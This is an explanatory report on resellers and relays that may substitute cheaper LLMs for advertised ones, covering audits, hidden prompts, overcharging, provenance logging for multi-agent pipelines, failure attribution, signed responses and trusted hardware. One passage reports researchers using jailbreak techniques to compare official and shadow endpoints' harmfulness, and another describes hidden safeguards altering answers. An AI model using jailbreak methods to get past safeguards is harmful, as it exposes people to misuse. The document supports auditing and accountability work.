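#### Added instructions and fallbacks

One of the two more expensive relays that Wu and colleagues flagged may well have been serving the right model. It answered 78% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 97% for the official endpoint. Its answers mentioned disabled tools, and it reported about 59,500 more input tokens per request than Anthropic's API did. The relay had probably added long coding-assistant instructions to each question, which may make Opus 5 worse at answering general questions. Customers would still have reason to complain if the relay didn't disclose these instructions.

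The second relay was no longer flagged once the researchers stopped counting refusals as wrong answers. Anthropic's fallback system, which can send declined requests to another Claude model, can also mislead an auditor. If a relay uses it but strips out Anthropic's notice, the fallback looks like substitution.

Fallbacks matter most when the test questions touch on dangerous subjects. According to Anthropic, requests to Claude Fable 5 that trigger its biology classifier are passed to Opus 5. A tester comparing two endpoints on biology questions could be comparing Opus 5 with itself, or Fable with Opus if only one side allows the fallback. To avoid this, the tester should use the same fallback settings on both sides and count declined requests separately. Evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lets testers list fallback models. If they list none,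 it records the refusal and its details.

None of these explanations fits the worst results well. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official endpoint answered all of them. The gap remained when the researchers left out refusals and was almost the same in a second round of tests. A weaker model is a simpler explanation than a drastic hidden prompt, though such a prompt could conceivably produce the gap. Wu and colleagues don't accuse the relay of anything.

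So the fourth premise needs a qualification. A comparison can show that the buyer isn't getting the official service, and sometimes that the operator has probably substituted another model. Passing shows only that the endpoint behaved normally on the questions it received. The operator may have recognized the test and sent it to the real model.

### Changes over time

Wu and colleagues tested 35 pairs of a relay and a model twice. Nine pairs failed both times, 19 passed both times, five failed only the first test, and two failed only the second.

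Three of the five lost flags had rested on accuracy gaps of less than nine percentage points, which chance could easily account for. One relay's deficit on GPT-6 Astra, however, shrank from 18 points to one. Another relay, which charged the official price, matched the official Astra in the first round but fell 25 points behind in the second. It sometimes answered as if the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. A relay that sent part of its traffic to an older model would behave like this. A customer who tested it only in the first round would have had no warning of the drop.

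The reference can change too. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Their method is very cheap because each request sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. A lasting shift in these log probabilities suggests that something has changed, which could be the weights, the software version or the chips. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, most of which served open models.

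For this reason, Wu and colleagues collected new official answers for each round. Even then, the official Astra's accuracy ranged from 95% to 99% across collections, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence that an API serves a different model.

Fresh answers from the official service solve the problem only if it treats the auditor like any other customer. Claude Fable 5 had hidden safeguards that altered some answers when Anthropic suspected distillation, though the company later agreed to make them visible (WinBuzzer, 2026). Researchers objected that such changes could distort evaluations. Audits are particularly at risk because a tester who sends thousands of similar prompts from one account can look much like someone distilling the model. If a hidden safeguard altered the official answers, an honest relay could fail the audit for serving the unaltered model.

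### How common substitution is

The lowest estimate comes from BazaarLink, a reseller. Its *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) describes 625 tests of 171 endpoints over two weeks in April 2026. Ten endpoints, about 6%, showed at least one sign of substitution. Of the 149 endpoints with enough data, two showed persistent signs.

BazaarLink acknowledges on its website that it sells AI API services, so it has an interest in the result. A low rate of substitution makes buying from resellers look safe, while failed tests at other companies make BazaarLink look better by comparison. The brief doesn't name the endpoints, so outsiders can't easily check the verdicts.

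The method was also cautious, since it required several kinds of evidence to agree and each endpoint received fewer than four tests on average. BazaarLink reports that the method detected 17 of 18 known substitutions (94.4%) and wrongly flagged none of six genuine endpoints. Six is too few to estimate the false-positive rate well, because a test that wrongly flags 39% of genuine endpoints would still pass six in a row about one time in twenty. False alarms can't have been that common in the field, where only 6% of endpoints failed. A greater concern is that the method may have missed substitutions, especially partial ones or ones involving models outside the validation sample.

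The other audits gave much higher figures:

| Audit | Period | What the researchers tested | What counted as a flag | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 31 Llama endpoints at nine hosts | Output differs from Meta's weights | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Late 2025 | 24 endpoints at three shadow APIs | Fingerprint matches another model | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 2026 | 28 endpoints on six relay platforms | Too many departures from the reference's recorded answers | 7 (25%) |
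| Wu and colleagues | 2026 | 20 relays selling one or both of two models | Accuracy differs from the official endpoint for at least one model | 9 (45%) |
| BazaarLink | April 2026 | 171 reseller endpoints | At least one sign of substitution | 10 (6%) |

The combined rate across these audits, 48 flags in 274 tests (18%), doesn't describe any real market. BazaarLink contributed 62% of the tests, so its method largely determines that rate. The audits also differed in what they counted and which services they tested. Wu and colleagues counted a relay once even if both its models failed, while the others counted endpoints. Gao and colleagues studied established companies, and Zhang and colleagues chose services that were popular with researchers and broke the developers' regional rules.

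Even if all five had sampled the same market, their tests would have given different rates. Suppose 10% of endpoints substitute another model. A test that catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 30% of the others will flag 36.5% of all endpoints. A test that catches half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 5.9%. Those figures are close to the rates that Gao et al. and BazaarLink reported, though nobody knows the true error rates of either audit in the field. Correcting for those errors would require testing, under realistic conditions, endpoints already known to substitute and endpoints known not to, and outsiders rarely learn which model a reseller used.

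Services also differ in degree, which a yes-or-no count doesn't show. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways using classifiers trained on answers from official endpoints. The classifiers attributed 97% of the official GPT-5's answers to GPT-5. Among the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97% and was below half at three. The researchers found no explanation for these differences in the gateways' public documentation.

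These audits indicate that some resellers deliver something substantially different from the official service, and that at least a few are probably serving other models. Nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how common either problem is.

### Harm to research and safety evaluations

If a reseller served another model, a paper's GPT-5 benchmark score may be that model's score, and readers who use the official API will be unable to reproduce it. A paper that compares two prompts is less vulnerable, because the same prompt might do better with either model.

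Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun any of the 187 papers they found, partly to protect the anonymity of the researchers involved, so it is unknown how many contain wrong results. They estimate that if 30% of the papers needed new experiments, the work would cost between $115,000 and $140,000, nearly all of it for researchers' time. The 30% is an assumption, and the estimate leaves out later studies that relied on the affected results. The papers that used the most popular service had more than 5,900 citations.

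Safety evaluations run through a shadow endpoint can make the official model look safer or less safe than it is. Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful requests using several known techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, sent them to official and shadow endpoints, and scored how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1. With one technique, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the shadow endpoints scored about 0.67. Someone testing through a reseller would have underestimated how easily the official model could be misused. For GPT-5 mini, one reseller scored 0.04 and the official endpoint 0.02, a difference too small to have much practical importance.

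The fingerprint test identified the Gemini endpoints as genuine, so a model check would not have protected the tester. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers use official access where they can. Those who can't should compare the endpoint's behavior with the official model's before they start, repeat some checks every day, and publish the endpoint's address, the dates and the raw responses. These records would let others look for a problem later, though they wouldn't prove which model answered, which a signed response might do.

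### Unexplained charges

A relay can also overcharge for the right model. In their second round, Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to the relays and to the official APIs, and compared the reported input token counts. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more tokens than the official API. For one short question to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's API reported 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400.

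Nearly all of the extra tokens at those three relays were reported as cached, meaning that the provider had already processed that text and would normally charge less for it. A hidden system prompt that the relay attached to every request would produce this pattern. The relay could also have made the number up.

At all six relays where the researchers could compare charges with account balances, the balance fell by exactly the listed price of the reported tokens. One of these relays also had a large surplus, so its customers were paying for the extra tokens, and checking only the price per token would not have revealed this.

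In the same study, the researchers screened 3,332 responses to coding and setup requests for tampering and found no malicious additions. However, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls after the researchers had told the model not to use tools. One relay returned 24 of them, and none of the four did it again in the second round. The official endpoints never did it. The researchers ran none of the calls, but an application that trusted the relay might have.

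Two of Lin and colleagues' ten gateways charged more for a set of GPT-4o requests than their published prices implied. One charged $11.09 instead of $6.81, and the other overcharged by 7.6%. The remaining eight charged what they advertised, but one of these still charged $10.14, more than four times the $2.27 that the official API would have cost.

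## Accountability when several models work in one agent pipeline

An agent pipeline completes a task through several model and tool calls, often using more than one model. When the result is wrong, people want to know which model wrote each step, which step caused the failure, and who is answerable for it. Knowing which model wrote a step helps answer the other two questions, because investigators have to call the same model again to test whether its step caused the failure, and a customer has to know whose model it was to complain to the supplier. But the model that wrote a harmful sentence may only have repeated an earlier model's mistake, and the company that chose an unsuitable model may bear more blame than the company that trained it.

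### A missing "not"

Suppose a supplier's lawyers use an agent pipeline to review a contract. One clause reads, "The Supplier may not assign this agreement without the Customer's consent," which means the supplier needs permission to transfer the contract to another company. The pipeline makes five calls, each to a different model.

| Step | Job | What the model passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extract the clauses | The supplier may not assign without consent |
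| 2 | Summarize each clause | The supplier may assign without consent |
| 3 | Rate the risks | Assignment: low risk |
| 4 | Draft the advice | You can transfer the contract without asking the customer |
| 5 | Check the draft | Approved |

The supplier follows the advice, transfers the contract to a sister company and is in breach.

If the lawyers kept only the advice, a fingerprint test could at best identify the drafting model. That model restated its input accurately, so replacing it would not prevent the same mistake. The step records point to the summarizer, because the word "not" is in the text it received and missing from the text it produced.

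The lawyers still need to know which model wrote the summary. If a relay used a cheaper model than the pipeline's developer ordered, the developer can fix the problem by changing relays. If the relay used the right model, the developer could choose a stronger one, or send the original clause to the later steps along with the summary so that one of them might detect the contradiction.

### Why inference can't replace records

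An investigator without records could try to fingerprint every step. At its best, Zhao and colleagues' test, which recognizes models by their errors in tool calls, named the right model in 96.0% of trials. If a method has accuracy a at each step and its errors are independent, the chance that it names all n steps correctly is

$$a^n, \qquad 0.96^5 \approx 0.82, \qquad 0.96^{20} \approx 0.44.$$

So the investigator would get at least one of five steps wrong about 18% of the time, and at least one of twenty more than half the time. To name all twenty correctly 95% of the time, the investigator would need to be about 99.7% accurate on each step.

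The errors may well be related, for example if one model appears at several steps and the test always mistakes it for another. The chance of naming every step correctly can then be anywhere from 1 − n(1 − a) to a. That is 80% to 96% for five steps and 20% to 96% for twenty, which is too wide a range to rely on.

Real steps can also be much harder to identify than the ones in that experiment. A summary of one clause might be 50 words long, and Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right only about a quarter of the time on paraphrased and stripped texts of that length. At that rate, the chance of getting all five steps right is about one in a thousand.

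The investigator also needs the output of every step to run these tests, and software that saves the outputs can save the model names at the same time. Fingerprinting is more useful as a check on those names, since a relay may have supplied a false one.

### What each step's record needs

Execution provenance is the record of which model, tool and input produced each step of an agent pipeline. Much of its vocabulary comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a general standard from the organization that sets standards for the web. It describes the history of a document or a physical object in terms of entities, activities and agents:

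- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organization or a running program, so the word covers far more than AI agents.

In the contract example, the contract, the summary and the advice are entities, and each model call is an activity. The agents include the summarizer, the company that built the pipeline and the law firm. In the standard's terms, the summarizing call "used" the contract, the summary "was generated by" that call, and the summarizer "acted on behalf of" the law firm. Under the standard's definition of delegation, whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

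A separate link, "was derived from," marks influence. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The painting activity used that paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, if the drafting model received both the summary and the original contract, a log would record that the call used both, but not which one shaped the advice.

To be useful in an investigation, a step's record needs at least the following fields.

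| Field | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model and version requested, and model name returned | Whether a fallback or a redirected alias changed the model |
| Endpoint | Whether the request went to the developer, a cloud host or a relay |
| Hashes of each input and of the output | Whether a saved text is the one the step received or produced |
| System prompt version | Whether a change of instructions came before the error |
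| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Whether a wrong fact came from a tool |
| Parent steps | Which earlier outputs this step received |
| Retries and fallbacks | Which attempt produced the output, and which model made it |

The time and sampling settings are also worth saving because anyone rerunning the step will need them. A hash can confirm that two texts are identical, but nobody can recover the text from it, so someone has to keep the texts themselves. With only hashes, the investigator could tell that the summary differs from the clause but couldn't see that the word "not" is missing.

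Research datasets often record less. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the cause of failures, records each step's input, output, the component that acted, and identifiers for the step and the agent. These fields are enough to trace the missing word to a component called "summarizer," but they wouldn't show whether the developer had switched that component to another model the day before.

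### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C standard to AI agents. It adds types for the agent, the tools it runs, each model call, the prompt, the response and the model, including the model's name, provider and temperature. To collect the data, a programmer adds one line of code to mark each tool and sends model calls through a wrapper, which saves the prompt, the response and the model's details.

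The test case was a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts how different control decisions would affect the next layers, and a program scores the options. An agent running GPT-4o then picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice can affect many later ones. Souza and colleagues show how the records let a user trace a decision back to the first sensor reading, retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, or follow a faulty decision forward to everything it influenced.

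This was a demonstration without accuracy figures. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the example queries ran on an imitation of the workflow. The software saved only an ID and a name for the agent, although the format can also hold model and tool versions. In the published code, the programmer types in the model name "gpt-4o." If the wrapper copies that setting, the record would still list GPT-4o even if a relay had served a different model, so the record should also include the returned model name and the endpoint.

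Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Wang and colleagues who developed AgentProv) surveyed 71 works on recording what agents do in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. They found that few systems combine detailed records with support for several uses, such as debugging, auditing and repairing a failed run. None of the 25 benchmark entries they cataloged covers the complete chain from the evidence and tool results to the final answer and any recovery. The descriptions of the logging systems, including PROV-AGENT's, also mention no signatures or other protection against later changes. The survey started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so it may have missed systems that do better.

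### When only the final text survives

People copy an agent's output into emails and reports, and the records stay behind. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tried to make the text itself carry the information. Each agent in their system watermarks its text with its own secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys takes one agent's key, gives every token a score s for how well it fits that key, and averages the scores over 64 tokens at a time. For the stretch that begins at token i, the average is

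$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i + s_{i+1} + \cdots + s_{i+63}}{64}.$$

The auditor repeats this with each key, and the agent whose key gives the highest average probably wrote that stretch of text. The auditor then looks for places where the top-scoring agent's lead shifts and treats them as boundaries between authors.

The researchers tested this on conversations among four, five or six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each of the nine combinations. The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.1, which were given the text without any keys, scored 19% to 32%. With six agents they scored 19% to 22%, hardly better than the 17% expected from random guessing if all six wrote equal amounts.

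The best method without keys was a statistical model that compared each passage with a prototype of every agent. It got 73% to 77% of tokens right, so the keys added only 5 to 12 percentage points.

Nian and colleagues also tested whether the recovered names help identify the agent responsible for a failure. They used Who&When, a public collection of failed agent runs in which people have marked the responsible agent and step. With the agents' names in the transcript, a language model acting as judge picked the right agent 35% to 54% of the time, depending on how it read the transcript. Without the names, it was right at most 4.17% of the time, and with the names recovered from the keys, 21.5% to 24.5% of the time. The drop to almost zero is partly due to the test's design, because a judge can hardly name an agent whose name isn't in the transcript. The judge was right about half as often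 with the recovered names as with the original ones, so keeping the records would have been better.

The method works only if every agent applies its key, and the researchers did not study attempts to forge or remove the signal. Ordinary editing also weakens the signal. Replacing 10% of the segments with unmarked text lowered accuracy by 5.6 points.

The keys also identify agents rather than models. Every agent in the main experiment ran the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and an operator could change the model behind an agent without changing its key. The keys would not have helped the supplier's lawyers much either. The drafting model wrote every word of the advice, so the text would carry only the drafting agent's signal, even though the summarizer influenced what the advice said.

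### Keeping a claim's source attached

A pipeline can also pass along each claim's history with the claim. Cao and Dou (2026) tested this in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each claim went through five models in turn, and every model had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one without any new evidence to check the claim against.

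In one version, a model saw only the previous model's text. In the other, it received a structured record with the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and the steps so far, and had to return the claim and those details in the same format. The researchers ran each claim three times through a fixed sequence of five small open models (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite), and through pipelines that used one of these models for all five stages. An automatic classifier then compared the final claim with the original.

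| Result after five stages | Five models, text only | Five models, with record | One model, text only | One model, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original | 31.33% | 95.73% | 62.67% | 96.95% |
| Contradicts the original | 20.67% | 2.07% | 11.37% | 1.57% |
| Average share of unsupported added details | 59.0% | 2.9% | 31.1% | 2.1% |

In the mixed pipeline without records, about one claim in five ended up contradicting the original. A dropped "not", for example, would count as a contradiction. Most of the damage occurred late, with the share of claims that kept their meaning falling from 79.27% after Llama to 41.60% after Mistral. Mistral may be a poor summarizer, but it always came fourth, so the experiment can't separate the model's effect from that of its position.

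It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the provenance. A model filling in a field for the claim may copy it, whereas a model writing a summary will probably rephrase it. A fairer comparison would have given both groups the same structured format and only one of them the source and support status. Cao and Dou say that the components need separate tests. None of the claims had evidence that settled them, so the experiment also couldn't test whether a later model would notice that a summary contradicts its source, as a model in the contract pipeline needed to do.

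Models don't always pass the records on correctly. At the fourth stage of the mixed pipeline, Mistral returned the complete provenance in only 64.60% of its outputs. Granite, the next model, did so in 99.93% of its outputs, but the test compared these only with the details that the surrounding software had given Granite, so the result doesn't show that Granite restored what Mistral had lost. Having that software keep the step records is therefore safer than asking the models to carry them.

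### Finding the step that caused the failure

Even a complete log records only what happened. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that a log can show that an agent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. A model's explanation of its step doesn't establish this either, because a model can cite a passage it did not use.

Researchers therefore define the cause by asking what would have happened if a step had been right. In the definition used by *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ̃⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that results from correcting step i and letting the later steps proceed from there. The decisive step in a failed run is

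$$i^* = \min\{\, i : Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}.$$

Several steps can meet the condition. In the contract example, either a correct summary or a correct draft would probably have led to correct advice. The minimum selects the earliest such step, which is the summarizer's. Choosing the earliest step is a convention, not a finding about the run.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses a different rule when a later component is explicitly assigned to catch errors. If the checker in step 5 was supposed to compare the draft with the contract, the benchmark would attribute the failure to the checker, because the pipeline could still have recovered until then. If the checker was only supposed to correct spelling, the benchmark would attribute the failure to the summarizer. Two benchmarks could therefore label the same records differently, depending on the checker's assigned job.

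#### Reading the log

The method that takes the least compute to look for the decisive step is having a language model read the log. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses a judge that estimates which correction would have saved the run, without testing that correction. Such judges often pick the wrong step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts the best accuracy at finding the step on Who&When at about 14%. Nian and colleagues' baselines, which used an old, small judge model, reached 12.5% to 25.5%. More complete logs help, according to *ReplayRCA* (2026), which cites *Seeing the Whole Elephant* for this.

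The labels in such tests can also be wrong, since people usually assign them after reading the same logs. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this by creating failures with known causes. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks. Accuracy on such data may not carry over to natural failures, which can have several causes or build up slowly.

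#### Running it again

The alternative is to test the correction. Shah's method changes a step, reruns everything after it many times, and compares the outcomes. It uses many reruns because models sample their answers, so a single rerun could succeed or fail by luck. Suppose the lawyers rerun steps 3 to 5 twenty times with the faulty summary and get wrong advice 19 times, then do the same with a corrected summary and get wrong advice once. The difference between a 95% and a 5% failure rate is strong evidence that the faulty summary caused the failure.

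Two errors can also produce a failure together. If the checker should have compared the draft with the contract, the bad advice got through only because the summarizer dropped the word and the checker missed it. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so testing the steps one at a time would give each of them full blame. Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, which averages how much each error adds over all the orders in which one could introduce the errors. Let v be the failure rate with a given set of errors present, S the summarizer's error and C the checker's. The summarizer's share is

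$$\phi_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{S\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{S,C\}) - v(\{C\})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and the checker gets the other half. In an artificial system where two steps interacted and a third had no effect, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. They added up to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. This confirms that the calculation works when the causes are known, but not that the method works on a commercial pipeline.

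A change that fixes a failed run does not necessarily identify the original mistake. *ReplayRCA* scores a diagnosis by whether the proposed change makes the run succeed, and notes that an effective change may come later than the earliest cause. Such a result is useful to a developer who only wants to prevent the next failure, but it could mislead in a dispute over blame. In the contract review, a better checker would have prevented the failure even though the summarizer made the error.

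A more basic problem is that reruns may not reproduce the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov (2026) saved snapshots of agents partway through their tasks and restored them with the same random seeds. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 states in one case and 20 in another. An investigator who compared the reruns only with each other would have missed these differences. Pakhomov therefore wants anyone who blames a step for a failure to measure and report how faithfully the saved state restores the original.

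For the contract review, this means the lawyers first rerun the later steps unchanged and check that they get the same bad advice. They need the same models to do this. If a developer has retired one, or its alias now points to a newer version, the lawyers can test only a substitute.

### Who is answerable

Even if the reruns confirm that the summarizer's step caused the breach, the lawyers still have to work out which people or companies should answer for it, because the summarizer can't pay damages. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. It treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, a body the actor has to answer to. Accountability differs from transparency because a company can publish its logs without facing consequences. It also differs from liability, which the paper calls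 "punishment without proof" when there is no accountability.

Chaturvedi and colleagues divide the actors into providers, who supply the model; integrators, who build an application around it; deployers, who use the application; and overseers. In the contract example, the provider is whoever supplied the summarizing model, the integrator is the company that built the pipeline, and the deployer is the law firm. A partner at the firm who had to approve the advice might be an overseer.

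The step records and reruns help divide responsibility among the parties, but only when combined with facts about what each promised or knew. The lawyers could start by running the summarizer a few hundred times on the same clause. If it drops the "not" in a third of the runs, the integrator probably chose an unsuitable model or wrote a bad prompt, and basic testing should have revealed the problem. If it does so once in ten thousand runs, the choice of model was reasonable, and the more serious fault may be that nobody compared the advice with the contract. If the integrator had warned the firm to make that comparison, much of the responsibility would shift to the firm. If a relay had secretly replaced the model, the relay's operator would be responsible for that, even though the integrator chose the relay.

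The firm would find it hard to avoid all responsibility, since it gave the advice to its client. The W3C standard treats delegation similarly, but it provides a way to record responsibility, and a link in a provenance record doesn't determine who has to pay.

### Objections to keeping records

Records detailed enough to trace the missing "not" contain the client's contract. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that agent logs can also hold passwords, personal data and confidential documents, and can themselves become a security risk. They recommend collecting less, restricting access, encrypting the logs and deleting them after a set time.

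A pipeline's developer can do much of this without losing the ability to investigate. The developer could keep the hashes, model names and links between steps for years, while the law firm, which has the contract anyway, stores the full texts under its own rules. In a dispute, the firm could produce the summarizer's input and output, and the hashes would confirm that they were the right texts. A hash can reveal a short text, however. Someone who suspects an output was "yes" or "no" can hash both words and see which one matches, so the software should add a secret random string before hashing.

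Removing names and contact details is another option, and it wouldn't hide a missing "not." When Nian and colleagues replaced such details with placeholders, their method still recovered the authors almost as well, with a small drop in two of the six-agent settings. But auditors can't check deleted text, so removing too much defeats the purpose.

The cost of storage is a weaker objection. If each of the five calls involves 20,000 tokens, a run produces about half a megabyte of text, and a million runs produce about 500 gigabytes. Storing that costs about $10 a month at a typical cloud price of around two cents per gigabyte. Setting up the logging and controlling access to the logs will probably cost far more.

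Reruns are more expensive. Testing every step of a five-step pipeline 20 times takes 200 model calls, because each change at step 1 requires four later calls, each change at step 2 requires three, and so on. A 20-step pipeline takes 3,800. Most organizations would therefore reserve reruns for serious failures. Wang and colleagues advise recording each step and spending the rest of the budget on making the steps rerunnable. Logging every token would cost more without identifying causes.

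The hardest objection to answer is that the company operating the pipeline usually keeps the log, which may incriminate that company. The survey notes that operators could edit, shorten or reorder the logs in the systems it reviewed. Though this matters little when developers debug their own software, it is a serious problem when a client suspects them of a mistake.

Hashes make careless tampering easier to detect. If the operator put the "not" back into the stored summary, the text would no longer match its own hash or the one that the next step saved for its input. A careful operator could recalculate all the hashes, so somebody else needs a copy from before the dispute. For example, the law firm could receive the hashes at the end of each run, or the model's host could sign its response. Neither would help if the operator had left a step out of the record from the start, or if a relay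 had supplied a false model name that the operator recorded in good faith.

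## Signed records and verified computation

A model's operator can sign each response with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if a single character of the response has changed. A signature covers one output and practically never matches by chance, but the operator has to supply it, and the signed statement may be false. A fingerprint can be inferred without the operator's help, but this takes many outputs and the result is sometimes wrong by chance.

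A signed record can support three separate claims:

- This output answers this request.
- This provider issued it.
- These weights computed it.

A signature over the request and the response is good evidence for the first two claims, but it doesn't prove that what the signer says about the weights is true. If a provider runs a small model and signs a response that names a large one, the signature is still valid. Signing does help the customer, because the provider can't later deny having made the statement. To verify the weights, the customer needs special hardware on the provider's side or someone who can repeat the computation.

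### Signing a request and its response

AEX, which Guan proposed in March 2026, adds a signed field to the responses of existing APIs and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose OpenAI supports AEX and a customer sends a question to GPT-6 Astra through a relay.

The customer's software asks for a signature and includes a nonce, a random string that it uses only once. It can also mark the signature as required, so that a service unable to sign should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. Software along the route may reorder the fields of a request or change its spacing without altering its meaning, so both ends first convert it to one canonical form. They then compute a hash,

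$$r = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{label} \,\|\, \text{canonical request and nonce}),$$

where ‖ means joining the texts, and the label prevents anyone from passing off a hash made for another purpose. OpenAI would hash its response in a similar way and sign a statement containing both hashes. The customer's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against OpenAI's public key.

If the relay had replaced "GPT-6 Astra" with a cheaper model's name, OpenAI would have signed the hash of the altered request, and the customer's check would have failed. If the relay had sent back an old signed answer, the nonce would have been wrong.

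Harmless additions such as a tracking number would also change the hash, so customers can choose which fields it covers. A customer who wants to verify the model has to include the model name, and should include the messages too, or the relay could add instructions unnoticed. The hash also records which of the customer's listed fields were absent, so a relay can't fill one in without being detected.

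A streamed answer arrives in pieces C₁ to Cₙ, and AEX links them in a hash chain. Leaving out the labels, the chain is

$$h_0 = H(r, e), \qquad h_i = H\big(h_{i-1},\, H(i, C_i)\big),$$

where H is the hash function and e is the hash of the request as the provider finally processed it (equal to r if nobody changed it). Every value depends on all the pieces before it, so deleting, changing or reordering a piece alters hₙ, which the provider signs at the end. The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way. If the connection drops after piece 40 and the last checkpoint covered piece 30, the customer knows that the first 30 pieces are genuine.

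#### Receipts for changes

Some relays have good reasons to change a request, such as converting it to another provider's format. A relay that does so can sign a receipt linking the hash of the old request to the hash of the new one. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from the customer's request to the one the provider processed. A relay that edits the answer, perhaps to remove personal data, signs a similar receipt linking the provider's original output to the final one. In that case AEX forbids checkpoints, because they would refer to the original stream and not to the text the customer received.

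A receipt contains hashes and a short label for the kind of change, but not the change itself. A relay on the customer's trusted list could therefore swap the model and sign a receipt that doesn't name the new one. If the model name was the only change, the customer could identify the new model by putting other model names into the original request and hashing each version until one matched. This wouldn't work if the relay had also added a sentence of its own.

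Guan states that AEX doesn't prove that a provider used particular weights or that it added no hidden prompt. It also doesn't prove that an accepted change was reasonable. The protocol has been tested only in a laboratory, on one computer with a simulated provider instead of a real model. In that setup, a prototype passed 60 automated tests, and checking a response took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

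### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter while a program runs in it. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the program, called a measurement. The customer's software sends a random challenge, and the hardware returns a signed reply, called an attestation, containing the challenge, the measurement and a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE. The customer's software checks that the signature traces back to the hardware maker and that the measurement belongs to a program it accepts.

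If that program also checks the hash of the weights before loading them and signs its answers with the key from the attestation, the customer has evidence that the answers came from those weights.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost in 2025 by running Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Measurement | Without TEE | With TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms |
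| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 |

The last row matters most to a busy host that charges by the token, and it shows a loss of just under 3%. The largest models run on many chips at once, which this test didn't cover.

The customer no longer has to trust the host to be honest, but must trust the hardware maker and whoever checked that the measured program does what it should. The customer also needs the correct hash of the weights. Anyone can compute this for a published model, but the developer has to provide it for a proprietary one. A TEE could then show that a cloud company is running the developer's weights. When the developer is also the host, the attestation mainly shows that the weights are the ones the developer committed to earlier.

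Nvidia already sells chips that support trusted execution environments (TEEs), in its Hopper and Blackwell lines. Cai and colleagues consider adoption by providers the main barrier. Besides the right chips, a provider needs software that outsiders can inspect and a way to distribute the hashes.

#### A relay inside a TEE

Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, run the relay, rather than the model, in a TEE. With each request, the customer sends a contract that lists the permitted providers, models, endpoints and prices, and specifies which route to try first and which failures allow a fallback. If the contract permits provider B only after provider A has timed out, a relay that goes straight to B because it is cheaper breaks the contract, even though B is on the list.

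The program in the TEE enforces the contract and forwards the request. It then signs a record that lists every attempt, the token usage the provider reported, the resulting charge and a hash of the answer. The customer's software accepts the result only if the record fits the contract and the hash matches the text it received. The relay's operator still manages accounts and quotas but can't read the requests.

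This is good evidence of which endpoint the relay contacted and which model it requested, but it isn't evidence of which model the provider ran, as Wang and Tian acknowledge. The design therefore helps a customer who distrusts the relay much more than one who distrusts the provider.

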